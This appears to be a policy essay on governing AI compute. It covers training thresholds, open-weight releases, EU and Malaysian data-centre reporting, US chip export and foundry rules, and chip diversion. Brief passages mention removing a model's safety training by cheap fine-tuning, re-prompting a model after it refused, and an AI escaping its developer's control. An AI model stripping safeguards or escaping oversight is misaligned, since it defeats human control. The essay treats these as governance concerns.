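Britain's AISI warns that the result does not predict whether open models will soon match the jumps it saw in April. A later test suggests they may take longer. The Decoder reports that AISI and its American counterpart tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 vulnerabilities in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. It also helped develop attacks without refusing.

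Such models run on modest hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, occupies 500 GB. One server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory and falls below every threshold in the proposals. Renting is also cheap. AISI estimated that one attempt at the simulated network attack, using 100 million tokens, cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Any advantage from controlling training compute is therefore temporary unless someone also controls the release of the model's parameters. If software companies get early access to a new model, a few months may be enough for them to fix the flaws it can find. A few months help much less against a biological threat, because new vaccines and detection systems usually take longer to prepare.

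### Fine-tuning, distillation and inference

Once a model is released, users can cheaply change what it will do. The simplest way is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further. Sastry and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers spent $200 and used one GPU to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which then answered most harmful requests. According to Ansari, fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training.

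The draft treaty tries to cover changes to existing models by prohibiting more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on them. Koopmanschap and Barten list this limit separately from those on new models. An H100 running for 1,000 hours at 40% utilisation performs about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, a seventieth of the limit. The limit might stop someone from adding major new abilities to a model, but it could not prevent them from removing its safeguards.

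In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The student can gain much of the teacher's ability with little training compute of its own, so counting only the student's FLOP leaves out most of the compute behind that ability. What the student gains may be limited, however. The Decoder suggests that distillation could help explain why Kimi K3 lags on cyberattacks. One plausible reason is that a student learns mainly from answers to its developer's questions, and a closed teacher may refuse to write an attack.

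Developers and users can also spend more compute at inference, such as by letting a model reason at length or make many attempts and keep the best. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports estimates that improvements made after the main training can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing threshold regime imposes any duty on inference.

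A limit on inference would be hard to impose through hardware. A model with 70 billion parameters performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to process 100 million tokens, the amount AISI allowed for each attempt at the network attack. An H100 could do this in ten hours at 40% utilisation, or four days at 4%. A scheme might detect the cluster needed to run thousands of attacks at once, but not a single attacker using one server.

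### Biology models that need little compute

Specialised models create a different problem, because even training them takes little compute. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, used less than 10²³ FLOP, according to Sastry and colleagues. Eight H100s could supply that much compute in a year. Once a model is trained, users can get a result with a handful of runs.

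The American executive order of 2023 set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. One protein model, xTrimoPGLM, soon exceeded it sixfold without appearing any more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also fall under the general threshold instead by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

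A chip scheme aimed at such models would have to cover single servers in thousands of university laboratories, most of them doing useful work. Controls on later steps in making a weapon, such as checks by the companies that make DNA to order, look more promising.

### Few places, and states that can agree

The claim that the relevant compute is in few places holds for the largest developers. O'Gara and colleagues count only a handful of frontier developers, typically with more than 100,000 H100s each. The claim is weaker for smaller developers, who might use untraced chips or combine several small clusters. *The Closing Window* says training thresholds work only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and any model below the threshold is safe. Distributed training threatens the first condition. As one possible response, the paper suggests asking internet providers to look for the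 traffic patterns of a hidden training run, though a competent developer might disguise them.

States have agreed before to prevent mass harm, in treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. A narrow aim can help a scheme attract members. The Kimberley Process for rough diamonds, for example, gained wide membership with a definition limited to stones that finance rebel groups. But it is much easier for states to agree that a harm is terrible than to agree to inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and still has no inspectorate. Agreement on cyberattacks is even harder, because many governments carry them out themselves.

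Proposals for an agreement on AI differ even more over training runs than over hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten found that only four of the eight proposals they compared set any compute thresholds. The threshold for prohibited training is 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft treaty, 10²⁵ in a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10²⁷ in the other two. Since even experts who favor an agreement differ by a factor of 1,000, governments with rival AI industries are unlikely to see any one threshold as the obvious choice.

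### Hooker's critique and the first filter

The computer scientist Sara Hooker makes the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She objects that no government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Small models often beat much larger ones. For example, the multilingual model Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Much of this is due to better data and training methods, which training FLOP doesn't measure.

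Hooker also doubts that anyone can predict the level of compute at which a dangerous skill will appear. Scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next piece of text, but particular skills can improve erratically, and researchers often fit the laws to fewer than 100 models. It is also unclear how to count compute for models that send each input to a few of their many "expert" components, because the rules did not specify whether to include the training of every expert. Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a moving one that selects the top 5% to 10% of each year's models, ranked on an index of several measures of risk.

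Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They call compute a "very crude proxy" because it is linked to risk only through a chain of imperfect correlations, from compute to prediction error, from prediction error to capability, and from capability to risk. But they reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. In their view, compute should be a first filter for identifying models that need a closer look, and tests of a model's capabilities should then determine which safeguards it needs. As a first filter, compute has practical advantages over any test. A developer can estimate it before training begins, a cloud company can check it without seeing the model, and a compute threshold spares small developers because compute rises with cost.

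Researchers still disagree, as *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) documents, but later work has mostly moved towards using training compute as a first filter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists many of Hooker's objections and concludes that training compute should never be the only test, though it may work as an easy-to-apply initial screen. *Beyond Training* also keeps it as a screen, but argues that it cannot govern what happens after training.

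The reply works well against the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because a harmless model can pass the closer tests and be exempted. It works less well against the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous ones. If the tests start at 10²⁵ FLOP, nobody tests a dangerous model trained with 4 × 10²⁴. Heim and Koessler would leave some of these models to other laws, and they see reasons to raise or lower the threshold over time.

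Hooker's moving threshold also has problems, especially for hardware. A model is no less dangerous after it drops out of the top tenth. A performance index can only be calculated after training, but the people running a chip scheme have to decide what to record when someone buys or installs the chips.

Heim and Koessler offer a better principle for a chip scheme, which is that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. Registering a cluster places little burden on its owner, so an authority can set the threshold fairly low and include many harmless owners. Licensing or prohibition is a much heavier burden and needs better evidence than a FLOP count. The draft treaty violates this principle by combining a low threshold with a ban, which is justified only if its designers are right about how severe and how near the danger is.

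### Misuse and loss of control

Many supporters of compute governance worry at least as much about loss of control as about misuse. In a loss of control, an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and people can no longer stop it. O'Gara and colleagues add a slower version in which companies and armies hand over decisions to AI systems to keep up with their rivals. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that more capable models are likely to have unexpected dangerous abilities. Proposals often group these dangers with misuse, but the two imply different scopes.

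Misuse depends on who has access, so a scheme to prevent it could exempt a well-known company that checks its customers and protects its models from theft. It could concentrate instead on anonymous rentals, unexplained purchases and developers who plan to publish their models' parameters. Old models remain relevant as long as they can help someone cause mass harm, so the scheme would ideally cover inference as well as training.

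A scheme against loss of control would start with the company that the misuse scheme exempts, because that company probably has the most capable system and, even with good intentions, could lose control of it if it doesn't understand what it has built. The scheme would cover the small number of very large clusters used for frontier training and automated AI research, including those in the United States, which export controls leave out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for the ability to pause AI development, gives example thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster, or about 100,000 H100s. Gaming cards and university servers matter much less, at least until algorithms improve substantially. The scheme would also need to cover large-scale inference, since a system that escaped its developer's control would still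 need hardware to run on.

A narrow hardware scheme is therefore better suited to addressing loss of control than misuse. Loss of control is likely to appear first in the largest clusters, whereas someone who wants to misuse a model can wait a few months and download one.

### What a narrow scheme can catch

A narrow scheme can still help address misuse, because open-weight models are also trained in large clusters. A training run the size of Kimi K2.5's would take 2,000 H100s about 12 weeks at 40% utilisation. An authority that required notice from operators of clusters above 750 H100s would learn of the run before it started, even though the run is below 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer could stay under the threshold with 700 H100s, but the run would then take eight months, by which time the model would be well behind its competitors. With a threshold of 100,000 H100s, the authority would miss the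 run.

Those 12 weeks matter because open release is irreversible. The developer of a closed model can monitor users, block dangerous requests, ban accounts and withdraw the model. AISI points out that the developer of an open model permanently loses these options once people have copies. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers asked again a few times. Testing an open model for biological and cyber skills should therefore happen before its release, while the developer can still remove dangerous material from the training data or offer the model only through its own servers.

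Hardware rules cannot reach the person who fine-tunes a downloaded model on one server or the laboratory that trains a small biology model. Lowering the threshold to include them would also bring in an enormous number of ordinary users and still miss some gaming computers. An authority can learn from a registry that a large run is about to begin, but it also needs the legal power to demand tests and to delay a release if the results are bad.

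## Scope by wider harms: repression, labour and the environment

Supporters of a wider scheme are concerned about harms that are already occurring: surveillance and repression, military use, job loss, concentrated market power, and the use of energy and water. Early notice of large training runs would not, for example, help a protester whom the police have already identified with facial recognition. Supporters argue that if governments are going to track AI hardware, they should use the records against these harms too.

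Setting a scheme's scope by a wider harm works only if the certificate attests something relevant to that harm, and if the harm depends on computing power closely enough for a hardware threshold to make sense. The five harms differ considerably in how well they meet these two conditions.

| Harm | What a certificate would attest | Does computing power track the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and repression | who the user is, and that the system does not identify or follow people unlawfully | poorly |
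| Military use | that the end user is not an armed force or its supplier | for some uses, such as weapons simulation |
| Job loss | which tasks the system takes over | poorly |
| Concentrated market power | each company's share of the chips it owns and uses | fairly well, across a whole market |
| Energy and water | electricity use and its source, and water use | well for electricity, less well for emissions and water |

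### Electricity and water in the European Union

The European Union already collects much of the data an environmental certificate would need. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) applies to data centres with an installed information technology power demand of at least 500 kilowatts (kW). This demand is the sum of the nominal power demand of the servers, storage and network equipment in the computer rooms, and excludes cooling.

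Operators of data centres above the threshold had to file their first report by September 2024 and now report every May. They must state each centre's owner, operator and location, its energy and water use, and its use of renewable energy and waste heat. The Commission and the national government can see the figures for each site, but the public can see only national and EU totals. About 770 facilities have to report, according to IO+'s *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (2026).

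On 21 September 2026 the Commission proposed turning these reports into public labels. National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026) explains that each label would grade two ratios from A to G. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the centre's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. A centre needs 1.15 or less for an A and gets a G above 1.9. Water usage effectiveness is the water used per unit of computing energy. A centre needs 0.1 cubic metres per megawatt-hour or less for an A and gets a G above 1.0.

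No data centre has to reach a minimum grade. The Commission is consulting separately on binding minimum standards until 14 December and plans a legislative proposal for the second quarter of 2027. The European Parliament and the Council had two months to object to the labels. Legal 500's *Data Centre Energy Efficiency* (2026) still described the labels as a proposal on 9 November. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027.

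These grades measure efficiency rather than environmental harm. A centre with 100 megawatts of computing equipment and a PUE of 1.15 uses 115 megawatts in total and gets an A. A centre with 600 kW of equipment and a PUE of 2 uses 1.2 megawatts and gets a G, although the first uses almost 100 times as much electricity. The label would not show this difference, because the scheme does not publish each centre's total electricity use, as InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026) points out.

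Electricity use is still the harm that computing power tracks best, since every operation takes energy. Emissions and water use also depend on other factors. One megawatt of servers running all year at a PUE of 1.15 uses about 10,000 megawatt-hours. Supplying that from a coal plant would emit roughly 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against a few hundred tonnes at most from a nuclear or hydroelectric plant. The same servers would use about 880 cubic metres of water at the limit for an A rating and ten times as much at the start of a G rating. A chip registry would have identical entries in all these cases. Electricity and water meters would be cheaper and more accurate.

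### Malaysia's planned disclosure duty

Malaysia's plan responds to concerns about both the power grid and smuggling. On 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that companies planning data centres would have to disclose who operates them, where they are and how many GPUs they bring in. According to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), he said the aim was to keep chips under American restrictions in the country for domestic use. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* reports that companies would also have to disclose their power consumption and the identities of large customers. The government also plans to charge operators for the electricity capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it.

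Johari later narrowed the duty, so data centres will have to declare only the GPUs that US export controls cover, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). He has not announced a minimum number of chips or a minimum power level. The digital ministry expects to put its data-centre bill before Parliament in 2027. Malaysia would therefore take its definition of a covered chip from US export controls. If BIS raised the thresholds in category 3A090, Malaysian operators would have fewer chips to declare, even if Malaysia's own concerns had not changed.

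Power figures can help inspectors decide where to look, but they cannot replace counting the chips. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts and the B200 at 1,000, and that neither necessarily draws its rated power in practice. Chips with a combined rating of 700 kW could therefore be 1,000 H100s or 700 B200s, and the B200s would have about 60% more computing power. The power used by other equipment in the building makes the estimate even rougher.

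Concern about energy need not lead a government to restrict AI. In February 2026 Malaysia's prime minister confirmed that the country was restricting new data centres with no connection to AI, to relieve pressure on electricity and water supplies (*Malaysia restricts non-AI data centers, citing energy concerns*, pv magazine, 2026). Centres that would help develop AI could get approval more easily. A scheme against catastrophic misuse would instead examine the AI centres and leave the ordinary ones alone.

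### Different thresholds, different buildings

The next table applies the thresholds to five imaginary facilities. It assumes about one kilowatt per H100, including the rest of the server and network, and proportionally more for a B200. Training runs at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, and the Malaysian duty follows 3A090.

| Facility | 500 kW or more (EU) | Over 12 million TPP (US remote access) | GPUs to declare in Malaysia | 10²⁵ FLOP within a year |
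|---|---|---|---|---|
| a bank's ordinary servers, 2,000 kW | yes | no | none | no |
| a university with 64 H100s | no | no | 64 | no |
| a laboratory with 340 B200s | no | yes | 340 | nearly |
| a rendering firm with 2,000 RTX 4090 Ds | yes | no | none | no |
| an AI developer with 5,000 H100s | yes | yes | 5,000 | yes |

The AI developer is the only case on which all four tests agree. The laboratory is the most important case here, because its 340 B200s would need about 490 kW, too little to trigger the EU's reporting duty, yet they exceed the American threshold for restricted companies' remote access. A fixed power threshold will miss more and more computing power as chips do more work per watt, though this is not a defect in a rule meant to address energy use.

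The EU rule also requires a separate report for each location, even for neighbouring centres on one campus. A company with 900 kW of equipment could avoid reporting by dividing it equally between two sites. An energy scheme loses only a little data this way, but it would be a serious loophole in a scheme about training runs.

### Human rights and military use in export control

BIS (2022) gave human rights abuses as one reason for its original chip controls, alongside China's military modernisation and weapons of mass destruction. BIS (2024) was more specific when it revised the controls, warning that advanced AI could help governments "monitor, track, and surveil citizens" and listing military uses from planning and logistics to radar, signals intelligence and jamming.

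The human-rights ground for the controls never had its own threshold. The 2022 rule applied the same tests of arithmetic speed and link speed regardless of the harm at issue. Those tests might suit a military supercomputer, but a facial recognition system does not need thousands of closely linked chips, and radar processing often has to run on small hardware in a vehicle or aircraft. Computing power is a better guide to large weapons simulations than to most of the other uses on BIS's list.

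The United States has older human-rights controls on particular goods, such as instruments of torture, an example the law firm Akin Gump gives in *BIS imposes new controls*. Such instruments are comparatively simple to control because they have few innocent uses, whereas most GPU buyers have an innocent use for the chip. The EU tries to deal with this through a purpose clause, which covers goods because of their intended use even if they are not on a list. Its 2021 regulation on dual-use exports can require a licence for unlisted surveillance equipment that may serve internal repression. However, the clause applies only to items specially designed for covert surveillance, so it would probably not cover an ordinary AI chip.

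For repression and military use, a certificate would mainly have to identify the holder. An exporter could check whether the buyer is an interior ministry, an army or one of their contractors, and refuse the sale or ask for a human-rights review. This check can work even for fairly small orders. It gets harder when the buyer rents computing power from a commercial data centre, or when a civilian agency shares its system with the police.

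Environmental records would not fill that gap. InfoCom notes that the EU's reporting duty exempts data centres that exclusively serve a member state's defence and civil protection, so the database omits some of the buildings that a scheme about military use would need to identify.

### Jobs and market power

Job loss has little to do with the size of a cluster. If an office worker reads and writes the equivalent of 50,000 tokens a day, a model with 70 billion parameters would need about 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to process them, which would take about 70 seconds on an H100 running at 10% of its rated speed. A server with eight H100s could process the text of more than 3,000 such workers in an eight-hour day. A laboratory could also use 100,000 H100s to train a model that it never releases and that replaces no workers. Whether anyone loses a job depends on how good the model's work is, what the employer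 decides and whether cheaper work creates more demand for it.

A certificate could attest that a company had consulted its workers or paid for retraining, but the employer would be a more natural holder for it than the owner of the chips. (Forced labour in mines and factories raises a different question, since it concerns how companies make chips.)

Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) describes Britain's Data Centre Covenant of October 2026, under which a "strategic" data centre can get help with its grid connection if it passes five tests. The tests cover energy costs, local communities, the environment, jobs and British suppliers, and security. The jobs in question are those that data centres create. The government has not yet defined "strategic". The Covenant shows that a government can attach wider conditions to something operators badly want, in this case electricity, without building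 a registry of chips.

For market power, a registry would be more useful. Epoch AI has already traced most frontier AI chips to an owning company, and a registry could give competition authorities better figures and regular updates. They would need data on both ownership and use, because a company that owns 30% of a country's AI chips and rents two-thirds of them to rivals uses only 10% itself but may still have power over the rivals' prices. They would also have to include small clusters in the totals, so a per-site threshold would be a poor fit. Chips are only one source of market power, alongside data, customers and control of popular software.

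### The analogy with carbon markets

Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, published by the World Economic Forum in February 2026, seems to offer a way to put a price on such harms. Christoph compares compute with carbon emissions. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total compute for them. Developers would buy and trade permits measured in units of compute. Independent evaluators would set a risk multiplier for each developer, so one with strong safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. Random audits and rising penalties would make cheating more expensive than complying.

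Christoph points out that emissions under the EU's carbon market have fallen by roughly 47%, and that compute is easy to measure because cloud companies already bill by the GPU-hour. That is a good argument for using compute as an accounting unit. But a carbon market also relies on a tonne of carbon dioxide causing the same warming wherever someone emits it, so the total harm stays the same when one factory sells a permit to another. Trading compute permits may change the total harm.

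Suppose two developers each hold permits for 10²⁵ FLOP. The first developer's work causes one unit of harm per 10²⁵ FLOP and the second's causes three, so together they cause four. If the first sells its permits to the second, the total harm rises to six units, although total compute stays the same.

The multiplier is meant to correct this. If the second developer needs three permits for every one the first needs, the permits it buys will cover only a third as much compute, and total harm stays at four. But this works only if the multiplier is right. With a multiplier of two, the second developer could use the purchased permits for 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would add 1.5 units of harm while the sale removed only one.

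Carbon markets also use multipliers, since a tonne of methane warms the planet more than a tonne of carbon dioxide, but those multipliers come from physics. For wider harms, someone would have to decide how many wrongful arrests are as bad as using a million litres of water, and two honest evaluators could give very different answers. Harm also may not grow in proportion to compute, since a police force that doubled its computing power might only identify the same people faster.

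Christoph concedes that "Compute is not harm" and would keep separate rules for particular applications. His market would cover only high-stakes training runs, where the multiplier serves a narrower purpose. It would be a mistake to extend the market to wider harms merely because compute is easy to count. Electricity use fits the carbon model most closely, but the EU's carbon market already covers the power stations that supply data centres.

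### Two clusters of 64 H100s

An interior ministry might run facial recognition on 64 H100s while a hospital network uses another 64 to read medical scans. The ministry's software would find the faces in each video frame and turn each face into a list of 512 numbers. If this takes 10¹¹ FLOP per frame, an H100 at 10% of its rated speed can process about 1,000 frames a second. At two frames a second from each camera, the ministry's 64 chips could process video from about 32,000 cameras. Comparing a face with a database of ten million people adds only about 10¹⁰ FLOP.

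The hospitals' software looks for tumours in CT scans. At 10¹² FLOP per slice, a scan with 300 slices takes one H100 about three seconds. The cluster therefore has time to spare, which the hospitals use to train better models on old scans.

Each cluster has a combined TPP of about one million and draws about 64 kW, far below the American and EU thresholds. Both exceed the 16-H100 threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but inspectors looking for prohibited training would find nothing wrong with either. Their chip certificates would differ only in serial numbers and addresses. Even inspecting the processors closely might not help much to tell the clusters apart, because both run neural networks that recognise patterns in images.

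A holder certificate would distinguish the ministry from the hospitals, which is useful at the point of sale. It would not establish that the ministry was doing wrong, since the ministry might be looking for missing children under a court order. To find out, an auditor would have to ask about things other than compute: where the images come from, who is on the watch list, who approved it and whether people can challenge a match.

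If an export rule did stop the ministry from buying H100s, the ministry could get the same rated speed from about 215 RTX 4090 D gaming cards, none of which 3A090 covers. The slow links between the cards would matter little, because each card can process its own cameras. A threshold low enough to cover these cards would also affect the hospitals and many animation studios. A law on the practice itself avoids this problem. The EU's AI Act, for example, limits police use of live facial recognition in public places to a few purposes, such as finding missing people, regardless of the hardware.

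### Agreement and the widening of purpose

A broad scheme would also need governments to agree on which harms to cover. A government that uses cameras against its opponents would have to certify its own police. Even a single government's reasons for controlling chips can change. BIS cited national security but did not mention human rights in the press release announcing its November 2026 rule on remote access.

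Supporters of a wider scope make two good points. One is that a scheme limited to catastrophes offers nothing to people whom surveillance already harms, and their governments may reasonably ask why they should help pay for it. The other is that wider benefits could attract states without frontier developers. Malaysia, for instance, gets little from a rule about 10²⁵ FLOP, but it has a clear interest in knowing how much electricity its data centres will need. Christoph suggests spending permit revenue on auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them, which might persuade more states to join than a promise to prevent a distant disaster.

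The first reply shows that governments should act on present harms, but not that a chip certificate is the right tool. The second is stronger, but the benefits do not require a broader definition of covered compute. A state could receive audit funding or grid data under a scheme that covered only large clusters.

A broad scheme also makes it easier for officials to use records for purposes that the people who supplied them never accepted. Under Malaysia's planned law, for example, operators would report power use and GPU imports, partly to help the government plan the grid. But Tom's Hardware reports that Malaysia is prepared to tell American officials, on request, which facilities hold particular GPUs. A record about electricity could therefore become evidence in an export-control case involving an operator's customers, whose privacy is also at stake. An analyst quoted by The Straits Times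 noted that most operators have confidentiality agreements with their customers, and called for a secure reporting system to protect commercial information.

The EU's data-centre rules have also widened, from confidential reports in 2024 to proposed public grades in 2026 and perhaps binding standards after 2027. But the Commission has had to publish each step, and the Parliament and the Council can block it. An AI authority that wanted to search the same database for undeclared clusters should have to go through a similar process, because operators supplied the figures under an energy law that treats each site's data as confidential.

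## Scope by supply chain: following chips from factory to data centre

A scheme can also cover the companies along the supply chain that make and move AI chips, as well as those that use them. One reason to do this is completeness, since few chips can go uncounted if the company at every stage reports what it made and where it sent it. An unrelated reason is clean production, for which a certificate would attest that a chip's makers used no forced labour and no minerals that finance armed groups. A scheme for completeness has to list every chip, including those from factories with terrible working conditions, while a scheme for clean production would reject those chips and would not need to know where the others ended up.

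### From design to scrap

Nvidia designs the H100 in the United States, and TSMC fabricates the processor in Taiwan. A memory maker supplies the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which TSMC joins to the processor in a single package. A server maker then usually installs the chip in a machine with seven others. A registry could draw on the records that all these companies keep for their own purposes.

| Stage | Who could report | What they could record | What the record might miss |
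|---|---|---|---|
| Design | designer | speed, die area, memory bandwidth, intended market | a false description |
| Fabrication | fabricator | customer, wafers, working dies | working dies reported as defective |
| Memory | HBM maker | stacks sold to each customer | chips that use ordinary memory |
| Packaging | fabricator or packaging firm | each finished chip and its identifier | work by firms outside the scheme |
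| Servers | server maker | which chips are in which server, first buyer | chips that someone later removes |
| Operation | data centre | owner, location, main customers | rentals through intermediaries |
| Resale | seller and buyer | new owner and location | private sales |
| Scrapping | recycler | identifiers of destroyed chips | false reports of destruction |

If a scheme covers several stages of the supply chain, one company's figures can expose gaps in another's. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 60 dies of the H100's size. If a fabricator reported that 40 worked when 45 did, it would have 50,000 unrecorded processors after 10,000 wafers. But each H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so somebody would also have to obtain 250,000 stacks without a memory maker reporting the sale. That would be hard to hide because only three companies produce HBM. This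 check doesn't work for gaming cards, which use ordinary graphics memory.

Packaging is probably the best stage to create the registry entry, because that is when the processor and its memory first become a usable AI chip. The identifier should belong to the package rather than the circuit board, since a repair shop can move a package to a new board. When a company builds chips into a server, each chip needs to keep its own entry. American law already controls chips this way, though it doesn't count them this way. National Law Review notes that a foreign-made 3A090 chip subject to US rules remains subject to them after a company builds it into a foreign server.

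### The global compute supply registry

*OHGOOD* and similar proposals start with the finished chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also covers production, through a global compute supply registry. Fabricators and chip suppliers would have to register their facilities and report production volumes, specifications and sales to an international body. A separate chain-of-custody system would track each chip after manufacture. Comparing the two sets of records could reveal, for example, that a factory had made 100,000 chips when the custody records listed only 90,000.

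Inspectors would compare the reports with factory output logs, customs documents and the purchase records of large cloud companies. Some of their visits would be unannounced. Governments would use the registry to refuse export licences to companies with suspicious figures, or to coordinate sanctions, but the registry itself would not block any sale.

The proposal would define a high-performance chip with standard benchmarks such as MLPerf, which measures how fast hardware completes AI tasks. Benchmark results reflect memory and link speeds, which total processing performance (TPP) leaves out, but they also depend on software, and nobody can benchmark a chip before it is made. TPP would be more practical at the design stage, perhaps with a benchmark as a later check.

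To guard against covert production, the proposal would also track the equipment and materials a secret factory would need. The first tier includes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, chip-design software and inspection tools. The second covers consumables such as photomasks (the patterned plates used in lithography) and process gases, and the third covers machines for advanced packaging and for making HBM.

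Sastry and colleagues thought a secret factory near the state of the art would be extremely hard to build, and the newer proposal doesn't refute this. A more likely problem is a well-known factory in a country that refuses to report. Keeping track of chipmaking equipment would help there too, because inspectors who know which machines a factory has can estimate its maximum output without entering the building.

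The first and third tiers look worth tracking, since few companies make or buy such machines. The second is much less attractive because factories use process gases for all kinds of chips. Gas suppliers would have to report on the whole semiconductor industry to help inspectors find a few million AI chips.

Even perfect records of new production would leave out chips already sold. Owners would have to declare those separately, and they would be least likely to declare the chips an authority most wants to find.

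### The foundry due diligence rule

A fabricator can be deceived about who its customer is. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces the US foundry rule of January 2025 to the diversion of TSMC-made chips to Huawei. The diversion showed how Chinese firms could use shell companies and intermediary chip designers to evade export controls.

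BIS responded with the presumption that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a. It applies to the 16/14-nanometre generation of manufacturing and anything newer. Under the 2025 rule, three kinds of company could overcome it by vouching for the chip:

- the designer, if BIS had approved it or it qualified as authorised
- the fabricator, if it also packaged the chip
- an outside packaging firm that BIS had approved

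To be approved, a designer must apply to BIS. Authorised status is a provisional alternative for designers from Taiwan and certain allied countries. The April 2026 Federal Register rule gave them until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval, after which applicants can count as authorised for another 180 days.

The third route left an opening for Chinese designers, who could not be approved or authorised themselves. A CSIS guide advised them to use an approved packaging firm from outside China, which could attest to the chip's characteristics. The November 2026 amendment largely closed this route. According to National Law Review, fabricators and packagers can no longer clear a chip as they could before if its designer is located in, or has its ultimate parent in, a country from one of three restricted groups or one of the five countries newly subject to licensing. Such a designer generally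 has to be approved or authorised itself.

A second change applies to chips that actually belong in 3A090.a. If their designer is neither approved nor authorised, moving them now requires a licence for any destination, including friendly countries. Whether BIS covers a chip therefore depends partly on who designed it.

### Television chips and Israeli designers

The 2025 presumption already covered far more than AI chips. CSIS noted that BIS could block the export of a 16-nanometre chip with modest performance merely because the exporter had no reliable attestation. The November amendment made this more likely by removing ways to get an attestation.

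Before the amendment, if a Chinese company designed a television processor with five billion transistors, a sixteenth of the H100's total, an approved packager outside China could have confirmed the low count. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* reports that a low count and the absence of HBM are no longer enough, and that the rule threatens chips for phones, televisions and cars. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) instead says the presumption applies to chips that meet transistor-count criteria. Samsung and TSMC seem to have acted cautiously in either case. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the two companies told Chinese customers they would stop some shipments until licences arrived, and that phone chips were affected. An industry source expected the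 United States to license ordinary phone chips but feared serious production delays.

The size of the disruption is unknown. 박 notes that not all shipments to the named customers had stopped, and The Vanguard USA reports that TSMC had not confirmed the pause. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese designers will mostly have to use older 28- and 40-nanometre processes. These would make a television processor larger and increase its power use, but they would severely handicap an AI chip, as BIS intends.

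The rule also affects designers in allied or friendly countries. Holland & Knight explains that a company headquartered outside Taiwan and the two allied country groups cannot be authorised, with Israel the notable example. An Israeli firm with a new data-centre chip therefore faces immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved it. Even an excellent record of checking customers does not count until BIS has considered the firm's application. A design office in Malaysia can face similar disruption even if its parent is American, because authorisation depends on the designer's location as well as its parent's headquarters.

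The amendment also affects companies that sold vouching as a service. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports concern in South Korea about the effect on Samsung's fabrication business and on packaging firms that had used the approved-packager route to process foreign designers' orders quickly.

Presuming that a chip is covered unless shown otherwise makes sense where the designer knows what the chip can do and has an incentive to lie about it. It also avoids the need to prove that a shell company belongs to Huawei. The harm from a wrong presumption depends on what happens when nobody can rebut it. If a television chip were wrongly presumed to be covered, a registry would gain an unnecessary entry that an official could later delete, whereas the export rule would stop the shipment. An authority can reasonably adopt the same presumption for record-keeping without adopting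 the ban, and it should give independent packagers a role wherever it can check their work.

### Diversion after sale

A perfect factory count does not help if the first buyer sends the chips elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that companies and smugglers diverted between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The top of that range is more than five times the bottom, which is unsurprising for a trade whose participants hide it. Even 290,000 H100s would fill more than 36,000 eight-chip servers, and could perform about 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. (Tom's Hardware gives 1.5 million smuggled Nvidia GPUs, but attributes the number to unnamed sources and does not convert it to H100-equivalents, so it is poor support for Epoch's upper figure.)

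Diversion also differs from the gap in ownership records that Koopmanschap and Barten describe. Some of the chips missing from those records may be legal, and a diverted chip may still be listed under its first buyer's name.

CSIS explains why it is hard to follow chips through paperwork alone. Exporters usually cannot see whether their customer passes the chips on, and a company that has used up its allowance can ask another to buy for it. CSIS was writing about the Diffusion Rule, but both problems apply to any scheme that relies on the buyer's statement at the time of sale. CSIS also doubted that BIS had the capacity to keep accurate running totals.

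### Location verification and its cost

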